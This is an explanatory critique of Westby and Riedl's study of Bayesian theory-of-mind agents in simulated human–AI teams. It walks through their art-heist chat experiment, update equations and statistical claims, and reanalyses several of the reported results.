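# Samuel Westby and Christoph Riedl on Bayesian theory of mind in human–AI teams

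## The problem of pooling knowledge, and the experiment behind the paper

In *Collective Intelligence In Human-AI Teams* (2022), Samuel Westby and Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University in Boston describe software agents that infer what team members believe from the chat messages they exchange. They used recorded chats from 145 people who had tried to solve a puzzle in 29 teams, and paired each person with an agent that processed the messages that person had sent and received. They found that people gave too little weight to what their teammates told them, especially vague hints that ruled an answer out. Teams did better when their members kept better track of what the others knew, as the model measured it. The people named the right culprit 66.2% of the time. In a simulation on the same chats, the agents reached 77.2%, and 82.1% when each could also pass one chosen message to each neighbour.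 No team in the study worked with the agents.

### The authors and their funding

Riedl is a professor at Northeastern University's business school and a member of the university's Network Science Institute. He studies how groups solve problems and make decisions, largely through online experiments and computational models. His 2021 curriculum vitae shows a long collaboration with Anita Woolley of Carnegie Mellon University and Thomas Malone of MIT on collective intelligence, a group's general ability to perform well across different tasks. It also lists Westby, who had previously studied mathematics and psychology, as his doctoral student in network science from 2020. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the main conferences in the field, published the paper in its proceedings (Westby and Riedl, 2023). The study became the first chapter of Westby's dissertation, *Focused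 and Panoramic Perspectives on the Future of Work* (2025). Westby had a different adviser by then.

Westby and Riedl acknowledge one funder, the US Army Research Laboratory, under grant W911NF-19-2-0135. Riedl's CV lists a $1.5 million award from the laboratory for 2019 to 2022, on what makes "human-autonomy teams" succeed. The award came from a programme called STRONG. According to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, STRONG seeks technologies that adapt to individuals and help new groups of humans and intelligent agents work together. The award's dates and subject fit the paper well, but it may not be the one that paid for the study, because the CV gives no grant numbers and lists a second STRONG award of $100,000 for "adaptive intelligent cognitive agents".

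The acknowledgement does not mention DARPA, the US defence research agency, but Riedl did hold DARPA money in the same years. His CV lists a share in an $800,000 grant on collective intelligence in "human-computer systems", with Woolley, Malone and Michael Bernstein of Stanford, and two subcontracts with companies. One was a $250,000 subcontract with Charles River Analytics for a system to help groups organise joint work. The company later described a similar coaching tool in *An automated tracking and coaching tool for group collaboration*, and traced part of it to DARPA's ASIST programme, which tested such coaches on live teams. The CV also lists a working paper by Riedl, Westby and Brennan Klein on "active inference" in small groups, a theory that minds constantly adjust their beliefs and actions to reduce surprise. Nothing in the paper or the CV links the DARPA grants or this working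 paper to the AAAI study.

### Theory of mind and group performance

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what other people know, believe or intend. Someone uses it when they realise that a colleague has not heard about a change of plan, and tell her. Researchers often measure it in adults with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. People look at 36 photographs that show only a person's eyes and pick one of four mental states, such as guilt or curiosity, for each.

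The Eyes test entered research on groups through work on collective intelligence, which borrows its method from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistical technique called factor analysis condenses those correlations into a single score. In 2010 Woolley and colleagues gave groups a varied set of tasks and applied the same technique to the results. One factor accounted for 43% of the variance, as Engel, Woolley and colleagues recount in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014). Members' own intelligence correlated only moderately with this factor. Groups scored higher if they included more women and if their members took more equal turns speaking and did well on the Eyes test. When all three predictors were in one regression, only the Eyes test remained significant.

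Engel and colleagues tested whether the Eyes test is still related to collective intelligence when group members cannot see each other. They studied 68 groups of four, of which 32 worked face to face and 36 communicated only by text chat. The correlation between the members' average Eyes score and the group's collective intelligence was 0.53 face to face and 0.55 online. The test therefore probably measures something broader than skill at reading facial expressions, which is relevant to Westby and Riedl because their teams also communicated only by text.

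Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) returned to the question with far more data in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*. They combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. The way a group worked together predicted it best, followed by individual skill and then the group's composition. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), measures of the collaboration process were about twice as important as the skill of individual members. The share of women also predicted collective intelligence, and members' social perceptiveness, which the Eyes test measures, statistically explained that link.

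Other studies have found weaker relationships. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled results from 857 groups and found a correlation of only 0.26 between the collective-intelligence factor and performance on further group tasks. *High-performing teams* (2024) reports no significant link between group performance and Eyes scores, turn-taking or the share of women. However, that study had only 29 groups, so its correlation of 0.27 for the Eyes test has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about −0.11 to 0.58, which includes both no relationship and the value that Engel and colleagues found. The Eyes test may also not separate healthy adults well, since most of them score near the top, according to research cited in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025).

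The test is also a poor predictor of how a team will do on any particular task. Using data from the 2021 meta-analysis, Westby and Riedl calculate that Eyes scores account for at most 3% of the variation in performance between teams, and on some tasks for practically none. The correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the variation, but in a score averaged over a whole battery of tasks. The weak prediction on single tasks is not too surprising if the collaboration process matters most, because people take the Eyes test alone and it gives each person one fixed score. Westby and Riedl wanted to measure theory of mind from the conversation itself, while the team was still talking.

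### Why groups leave useful facts unspoken

Westby and Riedl needed a task in which success depends on who tells what to whom, so they used a hidden profile task. Some clues go to everyone and others to only one person each, and the answer becomes clear only when the members pool their private clues. The design comes from Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), in which 228 students, in groups of four, chose among three invented candidates for student president.

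Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts. Candidate A was the best by design, with eight good points to four each for B and C. All three had four bad points. When every member read the full profiles, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its good ones. Each member had a different two, so the four could have pooled all eight. Only seven of these groups (18%) chose A.

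Discussion did not correct the error, even though Stasser and Titus had told everyone that the others might know facts they didn't. In the version that steered all members towards B, 25% preferred A before the discussion and 20% afterwards. The seven groups that did choose A all included at least two people who had preferred it from the start, so there is almost no evidence that any group discovered A's merits by talking.

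Stasser and Titus explain the failure partly by probability. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact that many people know has more chances of coming up. Suppose that anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of raising it, independently of the others. A fact known to all four members then comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to only one member comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the choice they already favour. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

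Westby and Riedl add a cause from the psychologist Raymond Nickerson that has more to do with theory of mind. People tend to assume that others know what they themselves know, so someone who holds a private clue may keep quiet about it, believing that the others already know it. A person or software agent with a more accurate picture of what teammates know would notice that they lack the clue and share it. Both the paper's measures of theory of mind and its simulated interventions are based on this reasoning.

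### The art-heist experiment

Westby and Riedl used data from an experiment on Volunteer Science, an online laboratory for social psychology. The 145 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and worked in 29 teams of five. Each team investigated an art heist and had to identify the culprits, the target and the day. Each question had five possible answers. For example, the possible culprits were gangs with names like "lion gang" and "snake gang".

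Each question had six clues. One, picked at random, went to all five team members as the public clue, and each member also got one of the other five at random as a private clue. Everyone therefore started with two clues and couldn't tell which one the others also had. All six clues together made the answer obvious. For example, in one team's chat about the day, one person ruled out Tuesday and another ruled out Wednesday and Friday, which left Monday or Thursday. A third then asked a teammate whether they had a clue against Thursday. They did, so it had to be Monday.

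This is a milder test than Stasser and Titus's. They distributed the facts so that most people would start with the wrong favourite, whereas Westby and Riedl assigned clues at random, and some people could make a good guess from their first two. In the simulation, an agent with only those two clues was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The experiment therefore tests how well people gather scattered evidence more than how well they abandon a shared mistake.

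Gathering the clues was hard because members could exchange messages only with their direct neighbours. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of the 21 possible networks that connect all five people. In a star, the person in the middle talks to the other four, who can reach each other only through that person. In a chain, three people have to relay a clue for it to get from one end to the other. The participants knew neither the shape of their network nor the size of their team. With 29 teams for 21 networks, most networks can have had only one team, so the data are better suited to comparing people with few and many neighbours than to comparing, say, stars with rings.

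Every message also went to all of the sender's neighbours at once, so participants, unlike the agents in the later simulation, could not send different messages to different teammates.

The teams chatted for five minutes, with each person receiving an average of 3.1 messages from each neighbour, and then everyone submitted their own answers to the three questions. They earned $0.75 for taking part and $0.25 for each correct answer, so at most $1.50 for about seven minutes. The bonus apparently depended on a person's own answers, in which case nobody earned more by helping a neighbour. The participants were strangers doing a short, low-paid task, and it is unclear how closely their habits resemble those of colleagues who know each other and care about the outcome.

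For simplicity, Westby and Riedl analysed only the question about the culprit. A person scored 1 for naming the right gang and 0 for a wrong one, and a team's score was the average of its members' scores. Scoring teams by their majority answer instead made no substantive difference. The overall score of 66.2% corresponds to 96 correct answers from 145 people, so about a third got the culprit wrong even though their team had all the clues it needed.

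No AI took part in the conversations. Westby and Riedl added the agents afterwards, by computer, so Westby wrote of an improvement in "simulated team performance" in a 2024 dissertation proposal. The researchers first coded the chat messages by hand. For each of the five gangs that a message mentioned, they judged whether the sender meant a strong no, a maybe no, a maybe yes or a strong yes. "It might be #4", for example, became a maybe yes for the fourth gang. Four codes and five gangs gave 20 possible observations, and the agents received what people had written only in this form.

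## How the agents infer what teammates believe

Each shadowing agent uses the coded messages to build a probability distribution over the five possible culprits for its own person, called the Ego Model, and one for each of that person's neighbours, called the Alter Models. An agent therefore has five models if its person is in the middle of a star and two if its person is at the end of a chain.

The Ego Model starts from the person's two clues and changes with every message the person sends. Each Alter Model starts with a probability of 0.20 for each answer and changes with every message from the neighbour it represents. If Player 3 writes "It might be #4", each neighbour's agent raises the probability of answer 4 in its Alter Model of Player 3 and leaves its other models unchanged.

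The calculation has five parameters. Four are information weights, one multiplier for each message code. A weight below 1 counts against an answer, a weight above 1 counts in its favour, and a weight of 1 has no effect. In the version that best fits people's answers, a strong no has a weight of 0.1, a maybe yes 1.45 and a strong yes 2. The caption to the paper's results table swaps the last two labels, which would make a maybe yes stronger than a strong yes, but a figure caption has them in the order given here. The fifth parameter, α_D, sets how much the Alter Models count in the agent's final answer.

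The only information an agent contains about its player is two clues, a list of coded messages and, in one of the analyses, a personal value of α_D. Brookings' *The most important question when designing AI* (2024) describes the agents as "digital twins" of the players, which makes them sound more detailed than they are.

### Where the approach comes from

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possibility, the prior, and multiplies it by how well that possibility predicts the new evidence. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) used this method to infer a person's beliefs and desires. In their example, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Most observers would guess that he was hoping to find a Mexican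 truck behind the building. The model reaches the same conclusion by working out how a rational student would walk under each combination of beliefs and desires, then giving more probability to the combinations that fit the actual walk.

Baker and colleagues compared the model's inferences with ratings from 16 people. The model matched the ratings substantially better than two "lesioned" versions did, one in which the student always knows where every truck is and one in which he never learns from what he sees. Westby and Riedl also test their model by removing parts of it. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues later extended the approach to inferring what a person can perceive.

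Westby and Riedl's agents are much simpler than the food-truck model. They don't model why people speak, or what someone with a given belief would choose not to say. The observer in the food-truck model also assigns probabilities to many possible states of the student's mind, whereas an Alter Model is a single distribution representing the neighbour's belief. A flat distribution could mean that the neighbour has no idea who the culprit is, or only that the agent has no information about what the neighbour thinks.

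The other source is neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. According to Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, anything that persists over time looks to an outside observer as if it were minimising its surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, which is larger for unlikely events. Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal that researchers use when the exact calculation is too hard. Westby and Riedl don't need this bound, because with only five answers they can compute every posterior exactly. Ramstead also notes that the principle is mathematics that no experiment can falsify, although experiments can test particular models built with it. Even if the agents predicted people's answers perfectly, we would learn little about the principle.

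The agents' structure draws more on Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*. They simulated two agents looking for food on a ring of 60 cells, neither of which knew its own position. Each agent had a "self-actualization loop" for working out where it was and a "partner-actualization loop" for working out where the other was. A parameter, α, set how strongly the two sets of beliefs influenced each other. Westby and Riedl reused both terms and the symbol, and applied them to recorded human conversations.

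### How a message changes a belief

The agents update each model with a modified version of Bayes' rule, the paper's equation 1:

$$p_i(s \mid o_{1:t}) \;\propto\; p_i(s \mid o_{1:t-1}) \; p_i(o_t \mid s)^{-\log p_i(s \mid o_{1:t-1})}$$

Here, s is one of the five answers, o_t is the latest message from person i, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the old probability by p(o_t | s), the information weight. Westby and Riedl first raise this weight to the power of the answer's surprisal, which they call surprise weighting, so a message has less effect on an answer that already has a high probability in the model.

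Westby and Riedl do not give the base of the logarithm. If the logarithm is natural, an answer with a probability of 0.20 has a surprisal of 1.61. A "maybe yes" for that answer multiplies its probability by 1.45 to the power of 1.61, or 1.82, raising it to 0.364. The other four answers still add up to 0.80, so rescaling brings the probability to 0.364/1.164, or about 0.31. A second "maybe yes" from the same person raises it to about 0.41.

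| Starting probability | Message about that answer | With surprise weighting | With ordinary Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | maybe yes (1.45) | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0.31 | maybe yes (1.45) | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | strong no (0.1) | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | strong yes (2) | 0.30 | 0.10 |

When an answer's probability is above about 0.37, its surprisal is below 1 and the rule dampens messages about it, as Westby and Riedl intend. Below 0.37, the rule amplifies them. One strong yes can therefore revive an answer that the model has almost excluded, while a strong no barely lowers the probability of a favourite. An answer that starts at 0.90 falls below one half only after five strong noes in a row, whereas ordinary updating needs only one.

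The damping applies only when one person reverses their position, because the agents keep a separate Alter Model for each neighbour. If a different neighbour rules out the favourite, the message goes into that neighbour's model and has its full effect. But someone who has just heard a decisive clue will reverse their position, and the agents will be slow to register the change.

The order of messages also matters. If a neighbour first calls answer 4 a strong no and later a strong yes, the Alter Model's probability for that answer falls from 0.20 to 0.006, then rises to 0.17. In the opposite order, it rises to 0.43, then falls to 0.10. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives 0.05 in both cases, because multiplication doesn't depend on order. Giving the later statement more influence could make sense for tracking someone who changes their mind, but Westby and Riedl justify the rule only as a preference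 for low surprise. The rule is better seen as a variant of Bayesian updating than as something probability theory requires.

Multiplying p by w to the power of −ln p is the same as raising p to the power of 1 − ln w. For a maybe yes, that power is 0.63, and 0.20 to the power of 0.63 is the 0.364 from before. Without the rescaling after each message, the powers would multiply and the order of the messages would make no difference.

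### Combining the models, and two measures of theory of mind

To predict its person's answer, the agent multiplies the Ego Model by all the Alter Models, each raised to the power α_D. This is equation 2:

$$p_i(s \mid \mathbf{M}_i) \;\propto\; p_i(s \mid \mathbf{o}^i) \prod_{m \neq i} p_m(s \mid \mathbf{o}^m)^{\alpha_D}$$

**M**_i is the agent's set of models, and **o**^m is the set of messages it has for person m. At α_D = 0, every Alter Model becomes flat, so only the Ego Model has an effect. At α_D = 1, each Alter Model counts as much as the Ego Model, so four neighbours who agree can easily outweigh the agent's own person.

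For example, a person's Ego Model might assign a probability of 0.40 to answer 4 and 0.15 to each other answer, while their only neighbour's Alter Model assigns 0.60 to answer 2 and 0.10 to each other answer. With α_D = 0, the agent predicts answer 4. With α_D = 1, it predicts answer 2, with a probability of 0.51 against 0.23 for answer 4. The prediction switches at an α_D of about 0.55.

α_D is also the paper's decision measure, an estimate of how much weight a person's final answer gives to what teammates have said. To obtain it, Westby and Riedl hold the four information weights at their best-fitting values and find, separately for each person, the α_D that makes the answer that person gave most probable.

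Westby and Riedl interpret α_D as the ability to infer other people's beliefs accurately and pay attention to them. But in equation 2, α_D only changes how much weight the Alter Models get, not the models themselves. So someone could score low either because they misunderstood their teammates or because they understood them perfectly but didn't trust them. Kaufmann and colleagues were more cautious about their own α. They argue that no single value is best in every situation, because an agent that relies too heavily on its partner can follow one that is confident but wrong.

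The communication measure, α_C, uses the messages that a person sends. For each message, Westby and Riedl calculate how surprising it should be to the recipient, given the Alter Model that the sender's agent has of that recipient. They describe this calculation in words, without an equation. For example, being told that it wasn't the lion gang should surprise a neighbour very little if they have already ruled the gang out, and more if they have been leaning towards it. The calculation uses nothing from the recipient's own agent, so it reflects what the sender could have worked out, not what the recipient knew. It also doesn't depend on whether the message is true.

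### Choosing what to pass on

For the simulated intervention, each agent could send one message to each neighbour. It had to pick from the messages already in its record, and it chose the one that would bring its Alter Model of that neighbour closest to its Ego Model. This is equation 3:

$$a_{ij} = \underset{m \in \mathbf{o}}{\arg\min}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{ego}_i}(\mathbf{s} \mid \mathbf{o}) \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{alter}_j}(\mathbf{s} \mid \mathbf{o}', m)\big)$$

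The action a_ij is the message that agent i sends to neighbour j, **o** is the agent's record of messages, and **o**′ is the part of that record that came from j. D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum, over all answers, of the first distribution's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The Ego Model is the first distribution, so the answers it gives the highest probability count most. If no message would reduce the divergence, the agent sends nothing.

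Suppose an agent's Ego Model gives answer 4 a probability of 0.80 and the other four answers 0.05 each, while its Alter Model of a neighbour is still flat, with each answer at 0.20. The divergence is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.20) + 4 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20), which is 1.11 − 0.28, or about 0.83. The agent can send either "maybe yes" for answer 4 or "strong no" for answer 1. In the simulation, Westby and Riedl used the weights with which the agents performed best, 1.95 for a "maybe yes" and 0.35 for a "strong no".

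The "maybe yes" message would raise the probability of answer 4 to 0.42 in the Alter Model and lower the others to 0.14 each, reducing the divergence to 0.30. The "strong no" message would lower answer 1 to 0.04 and raise the others to 0.24 each, reducing the divergence only to 0.74, so the agent sends the "maybe yes".

In this example the rule selects an opinion over a piece of evidence. That works well if the culprit is number 4, but if it is number 2, the agent has passed on its mistake. The strong no might have been a genuine clue, which would have helped the neighbour whichever suspect the agent favoured. Equation 3 doesn't include the correct answer, so the rule moves the neighbour towards the agent's own belief whether or not it is right. The agents can easily be wrong, because they treat false statements in the chat like any other evidence.

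The agent chooses only among messages that someone has already sent, so the rule also can't bring out a clue that its holder never mentioned. The simulated intervention relays what people have said to those who may not have heard it, which is narrower than the remedy for unshared clues that Westby and Riedl have in mind.

### What the model leaves out

An Alter Model is supposed to represent what a neighbour believes, but the agent builds it only from what that neighbour has said. It therefore leaves out the public clue, which every neighbour had from the start and which is one of the shadowed person's own two clues. This is partly defensible because the players couldn't tell which clue was public, but anyone who knew how the experimenters had distributed the clues could have inferred that each neighbour had one of the shadowed person's two.

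The Alter Model leaves out the messages that the shadowed person has sent to the neighbour, which is harder to defend. If Player 1 tells Player 3 that the culprit isn't number 1, Player 1's agent updates the Ego Model but doesn't change its Alter Model of Player 3 until Player 3 writes something. The agent may then choose to send Player 3 the same message again. Based on the published description, the communication measure has the same problem, because a person who repeats a clue to a silent neighbour gets as much credit for surprise the second time as the first. People tend to overestimate what their teammates know, but the agents underestimate it by assuming that a silent teammate knows nothing.

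The agents also count repeated facts as independent evidence. For example, one player might have a hunch about answer 4 and tell three others, who each pass it on to a fifth as a maybe yes. The fifth player's agent then has three Alter Models that each give answer 4 a probability of 0.42 under the best-performance weights. If its Ego Model is flat and α_D is 1, equation 2 multiplies the three together and gives answer 4 a probability of 0.86, even though all three reports came from the same hunch. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a person types out one of their own clues, which the Ego Model already included. To avoid this, an agent would have to track where each claim came from, and the coded messages don't include that information.

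The agents trust all their teammates equally, so a strong yes has the same weight whether it comes from a careful player or from someone who has been wrong twice. Westby and Riedl propose a fuller version, closer to the free energy principle, in which agents would learn how reliable each partner's messages are.

That could help, but much depends on how the agents judge reliability. In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022) simulated agents on a social network like Twitter. The agents inferred one another's beliefs from their posts and chose whose posts to read. The researchers built in an expectation that like-minded agents are better sources, and the model could reproduce echo chambers, in which agents became very sure of their views and hard to persuade. Westby and Riedl's agents could be built without that bias, but a five-minute chat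 offers little independent evidence of who is reliable, so an agent that had to learn this from the conversation might well end up trusting whoever agreed with it.

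## What the recorded conversations and the simulation show

### How well the agents predict people's answers

Westby and Riedl compared the full agent with three simpler ones. The prior-only agent uses its person's two clues and ignores the chat. The self-only agent uses the clues and learns from the messages its person sends, while the partner-only agent uses the clues and learns from the messages its person receives. For each agent, they calculated how often it named the right culprit and how often it named the same culprit as its person. They also calculated the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the agent gave to the answers people chose. It is negative here, and values closer to zero are better.

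| | Right culprit | Same answer as the person | Log-likelihood | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.2% | | | |
| Random guessing | 19.6% | 20.0% | −231.8 | |
| Prior-only agent | 48.8% | 46.6% | −215.9 | |
| Self-only agent | 63.6% | 73.0% | −146.4 | 0 |
| Partner-only agent | 76.7% | 66.3% | −133.7 | 1 |
| Full agent, best fit to people | 72.8% | 75.1% | −106.6 | 0.95 |
| Full agent, most accurate | 77.2% | 71.3% | −109.8 | 0.95 |
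| Full agent, most agreement | 71.8% | 79.7% | −118.5 | 0.45 |

Adding the partners' beliefs to the self-only agent raises agreement only from 73.0% to 75.1%, or about three people, but it improves the log-likelihood by 40. Agreement depends only on the agent's top answer, whereas log-likelihood also depends on how confident the agent is. When a person picks an answer that the agent gave a 1% chance, the log-likelihood falls by 4.6, compared with 0.7 for an answer at 50%. The self-only agent gave people's actual answers a typical probability (geometric mean) of 0.36, and the full agent gave them 0.48. People's own messages are usually enough to guess their answer, but their neighbours' messages help to show when that guess is unreliable.

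Westby and Riedl calculate the p-values for these comparisons with likelihood ratio tests, which check whether a model's extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. The standard test requires the simpler model to be a special case of the larger one. The self-only agent meets this requirement when compared with the full agent, because it is the full agent with α_D fixed at 0. But the partner-only and self-only agents have the same number of free parameters, and neither is a special case of the other, so the reported p < 0.0001 for that pair has no clear meaning. The partner-only agent isn't properly a special case of the full agent either, because the full agent uses the same information weights for its person's messages and the neighbours'.

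The ranking probably holds anyway. The Akaike information criterion, which can compare models that aren't nested, favours the partner-only agent over the self-only agent by 25 points and the full agent over the partner-only agent by 52. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence. However, both methods treat people's answers as independent, while teammates who read many of the same messages will tend to give the same answer.

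Westby and Riedl take the result to suggest that people model their teammates' beliefs, but people would give much the same answers if they just read the messages and added up the evidence, without thinking about who believed what. Every Alter Model starts flat, so with ordinary Bayesian updating and α_D at 1, multiplying four Alter Models together gives exactly the distribution that a single model would reach from all four neighbours' messages. The best-fitting α_D is 0.95, so the full agent differs from one that keeps a single running tally mainly in its surprise weighting. None of the simpler agents keeps such a tally, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

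The evidence that people give too little weight to their teammates is also mixed. The partner-only agent was right 76.7% of the time, although the researchers had fitted its weights to people's answers rather than the correct one. It beat the people by about 15 answers out of 145, using messages they had all received. But the α_D that best fits people is 0.95, the same as in the most accurate agent. Only the version with the most agreement, where α_D is 0.45, implies that people discount what they hear.

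The agents also had an easier job than the people. They received messages that the researchers had already interpreted, and they could use every one, including any that arrived just before time ran out.

### Too many partners, and the timing of messages

People did worse the more teammates they could talk to, although each extra partner gave them access to more information. The agents did best with four partners, when they outperformed people by 20%, according to Westby and Riedl. People with four partners received an average of about 12 messages in five minutes while also writing their own. In the abstract of the AAAI version, Westby and Riedl attribute the difficulty to a high "communication load", whereas in an earlier version they referred to central positions in the network.

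This is probably the study's best evidence that people fail to use what they are told, because the researchers assigned the networks at random and the agents had the same messages as the people. But it rests on few people. The 21 possible networks have 105 positions, and only 19 of those have four neighbours. If the teams were spread evenly across the networks, about 26 people had four neighbours, and a gap of 20 percentage points would amount to about five answers.

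People also did worse when their two clues revealed little about the culprit. Westby and Riedl interpret this as cognitive overload, but these people also had less information to start with, which would lower anyone's score. The agents predicted 48% of people's wrong answers, which is useful but leaves out about half of the errors a helpful teammate would need to catch.

Successful teams differed from weaker ones in when they sent informative messages. Their early messages contained a lot that should have surprised the recipients, and their later ones mostly confirmed a shared conclusion, as in the chat about the day of the heist. Weaker teams sent less new information early and were still surprising each other near the end. Teams that sent more messages did not do significantly better (p = 0.265).

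Surprising messages sent late may be more a symptom of failure than a cause, so it would be risky to conclude that teams should stop sending them. A team that has already found the answer has little left to say except to confirm it, while a team that is still confused will keep contradicting itself, which the model counts as surprising. The early pattern is easier to interpret as a cause, since a clue can only help people who get it in time.

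### Do people undervalue vague clues?

Westby and Riedl also argue that people pay too little attention to messages that rule out an answer, especially vague ones. They compare the information weights that best fit people's answers with those that make the agents most accurate. However, the weights they quote in the text differ from those in their results table.

| Message | Most accurate, text | Best fit to people, text | Most accurate, table | Best fit to people, table |
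|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong no | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| maybe no | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1 |
| maybe yes | not given | not given | 1.95 | 1.45 |
| strong yes | not given | not given | 2 | 2 |

For a "no" message, a smaller weight means stronger evidence. So in both versions, people react more strongly to a strong no than the most accurate agent does, which is the opposite of what Westby and Riedl conclude.

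The paper's text and table give different weights for how people interpret a maybe no. With the text's weight of 0.05, a single maybe no would lower an answer's probability in a flat Alter Model from 0.20 to 0.002, so people would be treating a vague hint as almost conclusive. With the table's weight of 1, people ignore it, while the most accurate agent lowers the probability to 0.16. The table is probably right, because the paper's graphs of human and agent performance use the table's most accurate weights. The text's two values of 0.05 also match what the table lists for the self-only agent, so they may come from the wrong row.

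If so, part of the claim still holds. People ignored maybe noes and underused maybe yeses. A single maybe yes would raise an answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.31 for them and to 0.42 for the most accurate agent. The AAAI abstract mentions only the underweighting of ambiguous information, which the table supports. People differ from the agent more on maybe yeses than on maybe noes, even though Westby and Riedl put more emphasis on clues that rule answers out.

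The statistical support is weak, though. Westby and Riedl report p = 0.012 for the difference in fit between the two sets of weights, the value for a test of one parameter. The sets differ in three weights, and a test with three degrees of freedom gives about 0.09. Testing all five parameters gives about 0.27. The data therefore don't clearly rule out that people already weighted messages in the way that works best for the agents.

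What works best for the agents may not be best for people. If a strong no were always true, its weight should be zero. The agents probably do better with 0.35 because some statements in the chat were false and the agents count every repetition as new evidence. Someone who can recognise a repeated clue has less reason to be so cautious.

Experiments on how people update their beliefs also give some reason for doubt. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence (overinference) and too little to strong evidence. The table's weights suggest the reverse. Both results could be right, because people can only overreact to a hint they have noticed, and in a busy chat they may not notice a "maybe". All of this is an interpretation of the published numbers. The Python code is public on Riedl's GitHub account, riedlc,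 so someone could settle which weights are correct by rerunning the fit.

### Do the two measures predict success?

The decision measure, α_D, explains 26% of the variation in individual performance and 51% of the variation between teams. These figures are large but partly circular, because Westby and Riedl estimate α_D from the same answer whose correctness it is supposed to predict.

Suppose two people have Ego Models that favour answer 4 and receive identical messages from a neighbour who favours answer 2, which is correct. If one person chooses 2 and the other chooses 4, their best-fitting α_D values are 1 and 0 respectively. They had the same information, and their scores differ only because one of them answered correctly. Neighbours' messages pointed to the right culprit most of the time, so people who followed them will usually have both a high α_D and a correct answer, whatever their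 skill at understanding others. The measure is also unavailable until the team has finished.

A fairer test would use the questions everyone also answered about the target and the day. The researchers could estimate each person's α_D from those two answers and check whether it predicts the third. Accurate predictions would be good evidence of a stable ability.

Westby and Riedl also found that a high α_D helps most in central positions and hardly matters for people with one neighbour. At the team level, they report a significant interaction (p = 0.04) with betweenness centrality, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others. This follows partly from the model itself, because raising α_D strengthens every Alter Model at once and so has more effect on a prediction that includes four of them than on one that includes one.

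The communication measure, α_C, avoids the circularity because it is calculated only from the messages. A team's average α_C over the whole conversation predicts its performance with p = 0.019. In a plain regression with 29 teams, that would correspond to explaining about 19% of the variation in performance. After the first quarter of the messages, α_C explains 8%, which Westby and Riedl also describe as significant.

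It is hard to see how Westby and Riedl got that result. With one predictor and 29 teams, an R² of 0.08 gives a p-value of about 0.14, and R² would have to reach about 0.135 for p to fall below 0.05. The correlation is 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.59. They may have used a different regression, perhaps with control variables, but they don't specify one. They also seem to have picked the quarter mark because the prediction became significant at about that point, and checking several points makes a chance finding more likely. Nobody could identify the quarter mark during a live conversation, because the total number of messages isn't known until it ends.

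The paper's best-known result compares its measure with the Eyes test, which explains at most 3% of the variation in team performance on a single task. The paper's measure explains 8%, an improvement of about 170%. An earlier abstract gave the improvement as 270%, apparently because 8 is about 270% of 3. Westby and Riedl corrected this in the AAAI abstract, but the Network Science Institute's page for them still has the old figure.

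Neither percentage is very informative. The 3% comes from a meta-analysis of 1,356 groups doing other tasks, and the 8% comes from 29 teams doing one task. In a sample of 29, a predictor unrelated to performance will explain 3.6% of the variation on average by chance. Adjusting the 8% for this leaves about 4.6%. A fair comparison would require giving the Eyes test to the same teams.

The Eyes test and α_C also have different uses, because people can take the test before a team exists, while calculating α_C requires part of the conversation that produces the result. Given Winquist and Larson's findings on unshared information, a more relevant comparison for α_C would be a count of the different clues a team mentions in its first few messages. If α_C predicted the result no better than that count, there would be little reason to interpret it as theory of mind.

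### What the simulated messages added

Westby and Riedl then ran a counterfactual simulation, which uses recorded data to calculate what would have happened under different conditions. They let each agent send one message to each neighbour and recorded the agents' new answers.

| | Right culprit |
|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 66.2% |
| Agents, no extra messages | 77.2% |
| Agents, random messages | 79.0% |
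| Agents, chosen messages | 82.1% |

The chosen messages improved the agents' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, or about seven answers out of 145. Random messages improved it by 1.8 points, so choosing the message well added 3.1 points, or four to five answers.

Westby and Riedl ran each simulation 100 times and compared the results for chosen and random messages with a t-test, which gave p < 0.0001. This shows that the difference isn't an accident of the random choices within the simulation, but every run used the same 29 teams. With 1,000 runs the p-value would be even smaller, but we would know no more about how another team would do. As a rough check, if five people's answers improved and nobody's got worse, a sign test would give p = 0.06.

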